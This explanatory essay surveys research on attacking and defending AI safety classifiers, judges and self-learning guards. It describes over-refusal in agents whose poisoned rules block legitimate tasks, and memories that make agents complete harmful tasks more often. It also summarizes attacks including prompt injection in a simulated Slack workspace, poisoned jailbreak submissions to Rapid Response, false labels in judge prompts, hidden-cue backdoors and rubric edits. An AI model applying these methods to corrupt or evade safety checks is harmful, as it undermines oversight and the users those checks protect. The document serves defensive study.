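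Lee and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that adversarial adaptation data could steer a model toward harmful preferences. They recommend filtering the examples for known harmful content, restricting the kinds of feedback users can give, and keeping a record of the examples and weights for auditing.

HyRe's weights are easier to audit than changes to billions of parameters, but an auditor needs to know what to look for. One candidate is the effective number of heads, which measures how widely the weight is spread. It is 100 when all heads count equally and 1 when a single head has all the weight. After 20 honest examples, it averaged 43 across the RewardBench datasets and ranged from about 22 to 76.

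In the 95/5 example, five false labels reduce it to about 10, which an auditor would notice. Three false labels reduce it only to 42, almost exactly the honest average, even though the permissive heads already hold a majority. An auditor would do better to run the adapted model on a fixed set of harmful requests and compare its verdicts with those it gave before adaptation. This would also detect one-sided examples with correct labels, which a filter for harmful content would miss.

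A more cautious design would leave safety out of personalization. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents another method for learning a user's preferences from limited feedback, suggests combining the personal reward with a shared safety model that filters unsafe outputs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that safety-critical information and content that harms third parties must follow one standard, whatever a user prefers. It also calls for tests that try to make personalization produce harmful adaptations.

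This separation would work well for a chatbot that learns how long or formal its answers should be. It is less suited to live content moderation, which Lee and colleagues propose as one use for HyRe in communities whose norms change faster than developers can retrain a model. There, the operator wants to adjust the safety judgment itself, and the new weights would apply to everyone whose posts the system checks.

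## Do safety classifiers change their verdicts when others write part of their input?

HyRe changes a reward model's judgment only when someone submits labeled pairs. A guard model built on a language model is more exposed, because it processes its instructions, policy and the content it judges as one piece of text. Anyone who writes part of that text can influence the verdict, including people who don't know the guard exists.

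### Why guards learn in context

*Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a safety classifier that Meta made by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a small safety dataset. Classifiers in this family receive a prompt with a description of the task, a list of unsafe categories, the conversation and a request to judge only the last message. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" by predicting the word from everything earlier in the prompt. Nothing in the model prevents it from learning from the conversation it is judging.

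The same is true of AI judges, language models that score, rank or approve content according to instructions in their prompts. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judge's verdict as R = P_θ(X, C). X is the content, C is the context (instructions, criteria, earlier messages and any labeled examples), and P_θ is a language model with weights θ. Changing C can change R even if X and θ stay the same.

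Designers often rely on classifiers changing their verdicts in response to text that others supply. The Llama Guard paper presents the ability of operators to put new categories or a few examples in the prompt as an advantage. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding one scored example to a judge's prompt to make its scores more consistent, so whoever picks the example helps set the judge's scoring standard. A developer who stopped a guard model from learning in context would also stop it from following an operator's policy.

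A guard therefore has to follow the policy in its input closely and resist influence from the rest. Even following the policy is difficult. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations with policies supplied in the prompt. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when it had to understand individual rules, and in 12.9% when it had to adapt to an unfamiliar policy framework.

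### Harmless documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they look up documents before they answer and add them to the prompt with the user's question. A guard that checks the whole prompt also reads these documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often adding the documents changes the guard's verdict.

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and used a keyword search to find five English Wikipedia passages for each. Five guards judged every query with and without the passages. They were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which the researchers prompted to act as guards. The guards also judged 54,179 responses from eight language models, with and without the passages beside the user's question.

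The passages were harmless and the query or response stayed the same, so a reliable guard would give the same verdict both times. She et al. call a changed verdict a flip. They set the guards' temperature to zero, which largely rules out random variation as the cause of flips.

| | Judging queries | Judging responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
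| Share of flips that made a correct verdict wrong | 72% | 64% (of 150 flips checked by hand) |

The passages contained no labels or instructions to the guards, and nobody had chosen them to mislead. An operator could cause the same errors just by connecting an assistant to an encyclopedia.

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable guard on queries, with a flip rate of 24%, but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on responses. gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable guard on queries and the least stable on responses. An operator who has tested a guard on one task can't assume that the result holds for the other.

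She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless queries from test sets designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The guards' verdicts flipped on about 14% of them, but only a third of these flips were errors, and the rest corrected false alarms. Adding harmless text therefore seems to push verdicts on queries toward "safe", which reduces false alarms but also lets harmful queries through. An operator who monitored only the false-refusal rate might conclude that the documents had improved the guard. Verdicts on responses showed no clear direction, since 46.5% of the flips checked by hand went from "safe" to "unsafe".

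The researchers suggest two possible reasons why verdicts shift toward "safe". Guards may associate informational text with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a longer input lowers their confidence. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a user could try to exploit the effect by pasting an encyclopedia article above a harmful question, though the study did not test deliberate use.

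One document flipped verdicts nearly as often as ten. When gpt-oss-20B judged responses, its flip rate was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight, and the other guards' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points as documents were added. But on harmful queries, adding documents made two guards' flips more likely to be errors. With one document, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips were errors, so corrections nearly offset them. With ten, 95% were errors. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%.

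The first document mattered much more than the next nine, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking the effect keeps growing with the number of examples. This suggests that prompt length, which Kim, Lee and colleagues found could weaken a chatbot's refusals, is not the main cause here. Some flips may come from the template, which added a standard instruction to answer using the documents whenever a query included them. That would help explain the first document's large effect, but the researchers did not test the instruction without any documents.

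The content of the documents has some effect. When the researchers replaced relevant passages with random ones, three of the five guards flipped their verdicts on queries less often, while Llama Guard 4 flipped more often. On responses, the flip rate fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five guards.

Neither fix tested helped much. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. The smaller gpt-oss model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. A prompt instructing guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on responses. But for four of the five, it also raised the share of query flips that were errors.

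An operator can avoid much of the problem by giving the guard only the user's question. This doesn't help when users paste in text themselves, and a guard that isn't given the documents can't detect harmful material in them.

### Poisoned examples in 2023 and 2024

Researchers had already studied tampering with labeled examples in a prompt, but mostly on tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. They tested false labels, altered example text, and correctly labeled examples that contained a hidden cue.

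One task in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2024) was to detect hate speech in tweets from ten labeled examples. With correct labels, Llama 2 7B classified 71.4% of tweets correctly. When half the labels in the example library were wrong, its accuracy fell to 55.8%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 74.6% to 57.5%. The researchers also trained a small model on a trusted tenth of the data to correct the labels before the main model read them. Averaged over different proportions of wrong labels, this raised Llama's accuracy from 63.7% to 70.2%.

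These labels were wrong at random, so the results probably understate what an attacker could do. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), small models trained on a simple numerical task tolerated random noise in the examples up to a threshold. Ordinary prompted models have no guarantee against errors chosen by an attacker, unlike certified few-shot classifiers, which can withstand a limited number of false examples.

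Altering the text of the examples can reduce a model's accuracy more than randomizing their labels. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a search algorithm to replace up to five words in each example with near-synonyms, and left the labels correct. On movie reviews, Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 88.6% with clean examples, 82.1% with random labels and 18.5% with altered text. Guessing would score 50%, so the altered examples either reversed many of the model's answers or made them unusable. GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 95.1% to 81.5%.

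Llama's accuracy fell by more than seven points even when the attacker could alter only a tenth of the examples. Having GPT-4 reword the examples raised accuracy from 18.5% to 52.1%, which is still close to guessing.

*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that put misspellings and word swaps in the prompt's examples. On a topic classification task, it overturned 59% of LLaMA 7B's correct answers with one example in the prompt and 98% with eight. More examples gave the attacker more text to alter. The attack was tailored to each test question, which is a demanding condition, but a version designed to work on unseen questions still succeeded 72% of the time.

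In a hidden-cue attack, the attacker adds a particular phrase or format to some examples that share a label. The model learns to associate the cue with the label and then applies the label to any new text with the same cue. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reported an average success rate of 95.0% on Meta's OPT models across three datasets. On one of these, a test of offensive-language detection, the attack worked almost every time and barely changed accuracy on ordinary posts. Checking the labels or overall accuracy would not reveal the attack. The attacker needs to control the examples and either the new text or the format of the prompt.

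The models in these studies are long outdated, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about current guards. However, GPT-4's smaller losses suggest that altered text affects stronger models less.

### False verdicts in the prompts of AI judges

Al Masoud and colleagues surveyed the security of AI judges in April 2026, examining 863 works and selecting 45 for detailed review. Eight described attacks on judges. The attackers hid instructions in the content or the judge's prompt, added trivial or distracting characters, poisoned the judge's training data, or edited its scoring rubric. None put falsely labeled examples in the judge's own prompt. In the one case of poisoned in-context examples that the survey lists, the attacker used a judge to help create them for a different system.

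The survey may have missed relevant work because it included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. Still, the absence of labeled examples from its list of attacks is notable, because its definition of a judge's context includes them.

The rubric attack is the closest equivalent in the survey. Small edits to a judge's written criteria lowered its accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard validation tests stayed reliable. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher than the originals, so a human reviewer would probably have approved them.

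Adding clean examples to the prompt may not repair a judge whose training data an attacker has poisoned. In one test in *BadJudge* (2025), clean examples raised a poisoned judge's ordinary accuracy from 53.8% to 85.0%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 95.0% to 93.8%.

Studies published since the survey come closer to testing false labels. In November, Yao, Yang and colleagues gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases with recorded decisions (*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, 2026). The 65 requests were borderline under nine real policies on matters such as refunds and travel insurance. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed. The prompt told the model to decide by applying the written criteria.

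Changing the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and by 33 points in GPT-5.6 Luna. In a similar test with invented policies, the approval rate rose by 31 points in Claude Haiku 5.5. Even on 45 requests that Luna had decided the same way all six times when shown no past cases, the rate rose by 27 points.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial. A request may look weaker when the cases beside it are stronger.

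This could make false labels more influential than true ones. The recorded decisions and the facts of the cases shift the approval rate in opposite directions when the labels are correct, so their effects partly cancel, but in the same direction when the labels are false, such as "approve" on cases that deserve denial. If the two effects simply add, switching between correctly labeled sets of cases would change DeepSeek's approval rate by about 16 points, compared with about 68 points for falsely labeled sets.

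In a separate run, when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, changing their labels moved approvals by 9 points, compared with 43 for near-copies. An attacker would therefore gain most from a false label on a case very similar to the one they plan to submit. Systems that retrieve the most similar past cases, including guards with a lasting memory, would then show the model that label when the attacker submits the planned case.

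A single earlier verdict can influence an LLM judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, first without and then with a note that the text was a revision and that its previous score was below the pass mark of 4. The score was random, but seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

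The same researchers also tested a classification task from industry with human-checked answers. A note with a wrong earlier label reversed about 10% of the model's correct judgments. In the grading test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the overall effect. When the judge doesn't need earlier verdicts, leaving them out of the prompt is a simpler remedy.

### Fabricated feedback to a moderator

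The most direct evidence on safety comes from hate-speech moderation. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a post was hateful, then asked it again after adding a fabricated human reviewer's note that argued for the wrong answer. The false label applies to the post itself rather than to an example, but it reaches the model through the prompt, as an example would.

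The table shows accuracy on one of the paper's two datasets before and after adding a note that combined a distorted definition of hate speech with a misleading explanation of the post.

| Model | Hateful posts, before | Hateful posts, after | Normal posts, before | Normal posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7% | 56.1% | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.3% | 64.2% | 80.2% | 38.9% |
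| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% | 38.1% | 66.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.0% | 59.8% | 91.5% | 30.3% |

Most of these models were easier to make too strict than too lenient, so a dishonest reviewer could get harmless posts removed more easily than hateful ones approved. GPT-5.1 was about equally vulnerable in both directions on this dataset, but it too was easier to make too strict on the other dataset. Llama 3.1 8B was easier to make too lenient. An operator therefore has to test both directions on the model it uses.

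The reasons in the note mattered more to some models than to others. A note that simply contradicted the first verdict lowered GPT-5.1's overall accuracy only from 83.9% to 80.5%, but lowered Gemini 2.5's from 84.8% to 64.7%.

Lu, Liu and colleagues added a second reviewer's note in favor of the right answer. On this dataset, Qwen3-8B then called almost everything hateful, so its accuracy rose to 99.8% on hateful posts but was only 7.6% on normal ones. Asking the model to judge independently of the reviewer raised its accuracy on normal posts from 6.4% to 47.0%, still well below the original 66.6%, while Gemma barely improved.

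### The missing test on guard models

No published study appears to have put deliberately false labels in the prompt of a current, purpose-built guard model. Hong and colleagues came close by reversing safety labels, but they had trained their reward model to follow whatever preference the examples showed. Yao and colleagues changed the labels in the prompts of current models, but the decisions concerned refunds and claims. A guard model might resist false labels better than these models because its safety training is more specialized, or worse because it is usually smaller.

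Researchers could test this by giving a safety classifier one to ten labeled examples before each of a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. They would vary the proportion of false labels and how closely the examples resemble the request, and record the attack success rate and the false-refusal rate. They would also need to run the same examples with correct labels, because She et al. found that even harmless text changes many verdicts. Without that comparison, the researchers could mistake the effect of adding text for the effect of the false labels.

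## What happens when a safety filter learns from the attacks it meets?

Some safety filters save the attacks they encounter and learn from them. This helps them keep up with new attacks, but it also lets every attacker supply examples that the filter adapts to. Researchers studied this problem in email long before anyone used a language model as a filter.

### A spam filter in 2008

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that learns which words are typical of spam. They assumed that an organization regularly retrains the filter on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write the text of some of these messages, but the filter always learns them as spam, because they are spam.

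An attacker under this restriction can't directly teach the filter to accept spam, but can teach it to reject legitimate mail by filling spam with ordinary words. Apart from an adjustment for rare words, SpamBayes scores a word by dividing the share of spam that contains it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Suppose "invoice" appears in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and 100 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which is evidence that a message is legitimate. If the attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the word, the score rises to 0.52, and "invoice" no longer helps a real invoice reach the inbox.

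The researchers packed about 90,000 common words into each attack message. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Users who lose that much mail are likely to turn the filter off, which lets the spam through. The attacker's share of the words was much larger than 1%, though, because each attack message was so long. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

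A narrower attack could block one particular message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defense that trains the filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if including it causes too many errors on a set of known mail. The defense caught every message in the broad attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrow attack, because that attack harms the filtering of a future message that isn't in the known set.

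### Rapid Response

People have broken even strong jailbreak defenses within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore propose learning quickly from the attacks that get through, instead of trying to build a filter that resists everything. When monitoring finds a successful jailbreak, a language model writes many variants that copy its style but ask for other harmful things. The developer then retrains a guard model to tell these variants from ordinary user questions.

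The researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot jailbreaking, and generated 1,000 variants of each. They used Meta's Llama Guard 2 to protect three chat models. After the system received one example of each kind, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on modified versions that were new to the guard.

The variants account for much of this improvement. A guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks still let through 12% of attacks on average, compared with 1.3% for one trained on the full set of variants. Peng and colleagues also tried placing the five most similar known attacks in the guard's prompt without changing its weights. This lowered the attack success rate too, but by less.

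Refusals of ordinary questions barely increased after retraining. The increase may be larger on other questions, since the harmless training examples and the harmless test questions came from the same collection of chats. The method also does not stop the first successful attacks, so Peng and colleagues warn against relying on it alone where a single harmful answer could do great damage. They add that attackers who knew how the system learned might tailor their attacks to it.

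### Poisoning Rapid Response

Huang and colleagues later designed attacks of this kind. Their attacker can submit jailbreaks but can't change the harmless examples or any label, much like the spammer in 2008. In their version of the pipeline, a language model turns 900 observed jailbreaks into 3,000 variants, and the developer adds 3,000 harmless questions. The model writes about three variants of each jailbreak, so an attacker can poison 1% of the training data with 18 submissions.

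The poisoned submissions still work as jailbreaks, so they pass the defender's checks. They also trick the model that writes the variants into producing harmless questions, which enter the training data labeled "unsafe." The guard, Llama Guard 4, then learns to block whatever those questions have in common. The table shows the effect of 1% poison on different kinds of harmless queries. Without poison, the guard blocked almost none of these queries.

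| Harmless queries that the attacker targeted | Share blocked after poisoning |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| Queries that mention ChatGPT | 95% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |

When the attacker targeted one academic subject, the guard blocked on average only 4.7% of questions on other subjects. A developer who tested the new guard on general traffic could easily miss the damage, for the same reason that the 2008 defense missed the narrow attack. If the targeted subject were law, a law firm would still find the service useless. The attack also worked on ordinary queries of every kind. Huang and colleagues report that the guard rejected up to 88% of them with 1% poison, and 39% to 50% across four test sets with 5% poison, compared with at most about 3% without poison.

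Huang and colleagues also found that poisoning 1% of the data made the guard miss up to 96% of harmful requests under conditions the attacker chose.

They tested two defenses. In one, a language model screened every submission before the expansion step. It wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean submissions and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones on average, and up to 24% for some versions of the attack. At the average miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through, which makes the attack more conspicuous but doesn't prevent it.

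The other defense replaced the model that writes the variants with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. False alarms on legal questions fell from 98% to 0%. But Huang and colleagues tested only fixed, handwritten attacks. Other researchers have defeated SecAlign with attacks that adapt to it, so the defense would probably do worse against such attacks.

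### Is there a conflict between speed, generalization and robustness?

Huang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that a rapid-response system can't adapt quickly, generalize well and resist poisoned data all at once, but they don't prove it. Their experiments give some support to a weaker claim, that when a system generalizes from a few cases, each case has a lot of influence, so each false one does more damage. In the smallest test by Peng and colleagues, one observed attack determined all 1,000 variants of its kind. If a poisoner had supplied that attack, every variant would have been suspect.

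The SecAlign result is evidence against the stronger claim, at least for fixed attacks, because the defense added no delay for human review. Huang and colleagues suspect that a specialized model that resists hidden instructions would write worse variants than a leading general model. That may be true, but Peng and colleagues got their main results with a Llama model of the same size as SecAlign. In their tests, switching from the weakest variant-writing model to the strongest cut the success rate of attacks on the retrained guard by about 40%, while increasing the number of variants cut it by almost 90%. A developer might therefore be able to compensate for a somewhat weaker model by having it write more variants.

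Both defenses also omit an obvious check, inspecting the variants themselves. It is much easier to notice that a harmless question about contract law has been labeled "unsafe" than to notice something hidden in a jailbreak. In the Sangfor pipeline that Ming and colleagues describe, a language model does this kind of check by comparing each synthetic sample's label with a description of the threat, and it sends mislabeled samples back for rewriting.

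Sangfor's harmless examples are also more demanding than Rapid Response's. When the guard learns a new category of harm, such as helping people gamble illegally, all the harmless samples in the batch concern the same subject. They might ask for material that discourages gambling, so the guard can't do well in training by treating every mention of gambling as harmful. Rapid Response uses general user questions, few of which may resemble the attacker's target.

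Even with these checks, a round at Sangfor takes less than a day. The company introduced the checks to improve accuracy, and an attacker who knew about them might find poison that passes. Still, they make it seem unlikely that the three goals are completely incompatible. Developers probably face a gradual tradeoff, in which each added check takes some time and catches some of the poison.

### A defense that writes its own rules

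A filter can also learn from attacks without any retraining. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe a system, SED for short, that writes security rules for a software agent. It works in a loop:

1. Before the agent starts a task, the system finds the three most relevant rules in its library, along with any more general rules that cover them, and adds them to the agent's instructions.
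2. After the task, a language model acting as a judge reads the full record of the agent's actions and decides whether the agent did something harmful.
3. If it did, another call to the model turns the episode into one or more rules. Each rule states when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.
4. The system merges a new rule with an existing one, files it under a broader rule or adds it separately.

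SED gives strong protection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working, such as a web page or a message. SED reduced the success rate of these attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash from 49% to 0.4%. Against a jailbreaking method that adapts to the defense, it reduced the rate from 50% to 7.8%, while the best of four other defenses lowered it only to 35.2%. Turning successful attacks into general rules contributed to this, since the adaptive method succeeded 19.7% of the time when the system only stored the attacks.

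Le and colleagues also found that rules from 11 harmful episodes raised the agent's refusals of legitimate tasks from 0% to 5.1% on one test. Performance on these tasks fell a little further when the system kept learning during them. Some of the tasks involved steps that look harmful out of context, such as paying an investigator through a site on the dark web. The judge counted them as harmful, and the system wrote rules that blocked similar tasks.

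Noor and Jiang (2026) showed in November, in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, that an attacker can cause this side effect deliberately. Their agent, built on Nvidia's Nemotron model, worked in a simulated Slack workspace. One message there contained a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent obeyed it. The judge correctly classified the episode as harmful. The system should then have written a rule to ignore membership changes requested in untrusted messages, but it often wrote one that classified membership changes themselves as unsafe.

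Over ten runs with five legitimate membership tasks each, the agent completed all 50 tasks before the poisoning and only 18 afterward. Every run included at least one unnecessary refusal. The agent still completed all the unrelated tasks and resisted the original attack in all 60 attempts, so an operator who watched only the attack success rate would have seen no problem with the defense.

A single poisoned episode caused all of this, and more of them did not broaden the rule. Later harmless use raised success on the legitimate tasks to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in the library and still blocked requests to add several people at once.

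The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did, and the poisoning worked on it too, though less consistently. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 ignored the hidden instructions in all 16 of their tests, as did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 16 tests in a banking setting. These agents did nothing harmful, so SED had no harmful episodes to learn from. Better resistance to prompt injection therefore also protects the learning process. A hostile user might still create a harmful episode by directly asking the agent to do something harmful, but Noor and Jiang did not test this.

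They did test five ways to corrupt SED more directly, and all of them failed:

- Text that the attacker wanted to preserve in a rule disappeared, because the system writes a summary of the episode instead of copying it.
- Extra memories did not push a useful rule out of the results, because the system retrieves rules by relevance.
- Attempts to have the system merge related rules into an unsafe one left the protection intact or made it stronger.
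- False reports of harmful actions, such as forged audit logs, did not fool the judge in any of ten attempts.
- Splitting a harmful action into innocent-looking steps did not fool it either, in three attempts.

These samples are small, and ten attempts in a row would still fail about one time in twenty if the real success rate were 26%. But the results fit with the successful attack, in which the judge's decision was correct and the system generalized too far from it.

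The same fault can appear without an attacker. Noor and Jiang saw the judge classify legitimate actions as harmful, including adding a colleague to a channel and summarizing a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. Each such mistake can lead to a restrictive rule. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens, but Le and colleagues had observed it in their own tests, so it is probably not specific to one setup.

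### Fixes that narrow the rules

Noor and Jiang tried two ways to prevent overly broad rules. One gives the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request alongside the harmful episode, as an example of what to allow. They took this idea from an earlier system described in *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

The other fix is to test each new rule before saving it. A language model generates eight legitimate requests involving the same kind of action, and the system checks whether the rule would block them. It also checks whether the rule includes a condition about who made the request. If the rule is too broad, the model has two chances to narrow it so that it still covers the original attack.

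| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no fix | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, with a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, with the breadth test | 88% | 60% |

The table shows success on legitimate tasks. On Nemotron, the fixes recovered 30 and 36 percentage points from the baseline of 52%. The 36% figure came from a separate batch of runs, so comparing the fixes with it would overstate their gains. Neither fix weakened the protection against the original attack. Noor and Jiang don't claim that either fix is better, because the ranking differs between the two agents and the difference on Nemotron could be due to chance.

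The breadth test has a practical advantage, because nobody has to choose the legitimate example by hand. It also covers more cases. With the breadth test, Nemotron completed a request to add several people at once in eight of ten runs, compared with three of ten with the single legitimate example.

The agent's rule correctly allowed requests from authorized users, but the agent still refused some that resembled the attack. Checking the rule's wording can't catch this problem, so a developer would have to test the agent with the rule in place.

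### Pairing harmful and harmless cases

Membrane, the system that Noor and Jiang borrowed from, is a guard with a memory. Each entry describes a type of attack and includes, from the start, conditions for blocking a request and conditions for allowing similar ones. An entry about fictional stories that ask for weapon-making instructions might also allow requests to brainstorm safety procedures.

The system learns from pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. After the guard has judged both, a language model decides whether to create, change or delete an entry. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the closest entries, a second model discards those that don't apply, and the guard reads the rest before judging the request.

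Two parts of this design reduce refusals of harmless tasks. On AgentHarm, which tests agents with harmful and harmless tasks, the full system refused 6.3% of the harmless ones. It refused 20.5% without the two sets of conditions and 26.2% without learning from pairs. But removing the paired conditions also lowered the attack success rate from 25.9% to 19.4%, so they make the guard somewhat more permissive. Membrane also remains weak against some attacks, and a method that rewrites harmful requests persuasively still got through 53% of the time on the same test.

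Choi and colleagues then poisoned the memory in two experiments, one to make the guard refuse harmless requests and the other to make it accept harmful ones. One attacker could only feed false cases into the learning process, while a stronger one could write entries directly into the memory.

| Attacker's access | Poison added | False refusals, when the poison should over-tighten | Attack success, when the poison should loosen |
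|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Learning process | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Learning process | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Direct writing | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| Direct writing | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Direct writing, low weight for unvetted entries | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Direct writing, low weight for unvetted entries | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% |

With direct access and 20% poison, the attacker tripled the false-refusal rate but could not raise the attack success rate. When the attacker tried to loosen the guard through the learning process, also with 20% poison, the effect was the opposite of what was intended, and false refusals rose from 5.0% to 9.2%. The false entries still described attacks, which may have made the guard more likely to refuse similar inputs.

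The last two rows of the table show a defense based on provenance, the record of where an entry came from. The system multiplies each entry's similarity to the request by 1 if the entry is vetted and by 0.1 if it is not, then retrieves the entries with the highest results. This undid the damage completely, because even an unrelated vetted entry ranks above an unvetted entry that matches the request perfectly. Membrane measures similarity as (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers that represent the request and the entry. An unrelated vetted entry has a c of about 0, so it scores about 0.5, while the perfect unvetted match scores only 0.1 after weighting.

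In practice, the low weight excludes unvetted entries as long as there are enough vetted ones to fill the results. An honest entry about a new attack would also have no effect until someone vetted it. The defense protects the memory by delaying learning, so its value depends on how quickly and how well people vet new entries. An operator could accept some risk and speed up learning by choosing a weight closer to 1, but Choi and colleagues report results only for weights of 0.1 and 1.

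They also leave out an attacker who knows both the guard's instructions and the memory's format, and writes entries to exploit the conditions for allowing requests. That attacker would have the best chance of loosening the guard, so the table doesn't show that Membrane can't be loosened.

### Why was over-tightening easier?

In SED, the main reason is that the system stores only harmful episodes and writes only cautionary rules. This makes it almost tighten-only, like Amazon's denied-topic form. An attacker can loosen it only by hiding or distorting existing rules, and attempts to do this failed. Over-tightening it is easier, because the attacker only has to provide a real attack and let the system overreact.

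This can't be the whole explanation for Membrane, whose entries also cover what to allow. The guard uses a retrieved entry only as advice and makes the final decision itself. Its underlying model already has safety training, so an entry that recommends accepting an obviously harmful request has to overcome that training. An entry that recommends refusing a harmless request only has to create doubt, and the harmless requests in this test were meant to resemble harmful ones.

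The starting rates allow a rough check of how much this difference in difficulty explains. Raising false refusals from 10.8% to 32.1% multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 3.9. If poison in the other direction had multiplied the odds of a successful attack by the same factor, the attack success rate would have risen from 2.1% to about 7.7%, but it stayed at 2.1%. The guard's decisions on harmful requests therefore seem to have been harder to change, even after allowing for the lower starting rate. Because the calculation wrongly assumes that all requests are equally easy to change, it can only suggest that the guard gave less weight to advice to accept than to advice to refuse.

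People who attack a filter naturally produce harmful examples, and a filter that learns from attacks labels them as harmful. To supply a false example of something harmless, the attacker has to corrupt a label or reach a different part of the training data. Nelson and colleagues made the same point in 2008, noting that attack mail labeled "legitimate" could have let more spam through.

### Memories that loosen safety

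The pattern doesn't hold for every system that learns from experience. Huang and colleagues loosened a retrained guard even though they could add only examples labeled "unsafe." Llama 3.1 8B was also easier to loosen than to tighten in the moderation experiments with fabricated reviewer notes.

The clearest exceptions are agents that store experience to get better at their work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents complete ordinary web tasks and save what they had learned. The memory contained nothing harmful, and nobody had tampered with it. The researchers then gave the agents harmful web tasks. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length.

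| Model | Attack success without memory | With memories of harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The control matters because long prompts can weaken refusals whatever they contain. Here length had little effect, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the change. The memories described how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Retrieving more of them at a time also made the agents less safe, although each memory was harmless on its own.

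*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6% as the agent's memory grew. No attacker supplied these examples either. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a reviewer checking each memory for harmful content would have approved the memories of harmless tasks.

When the agents also met harmful tasks and stored their refusals, the stored refusals counteracted the loosening but led the agents to refuse harmless requests too. Storing completed tasks therefore seems to make an agent more likely to act, while storing attacks makes it more likely to refuse. An agent that stores both could drift either way, depending on which memories it retrieves for a given task.

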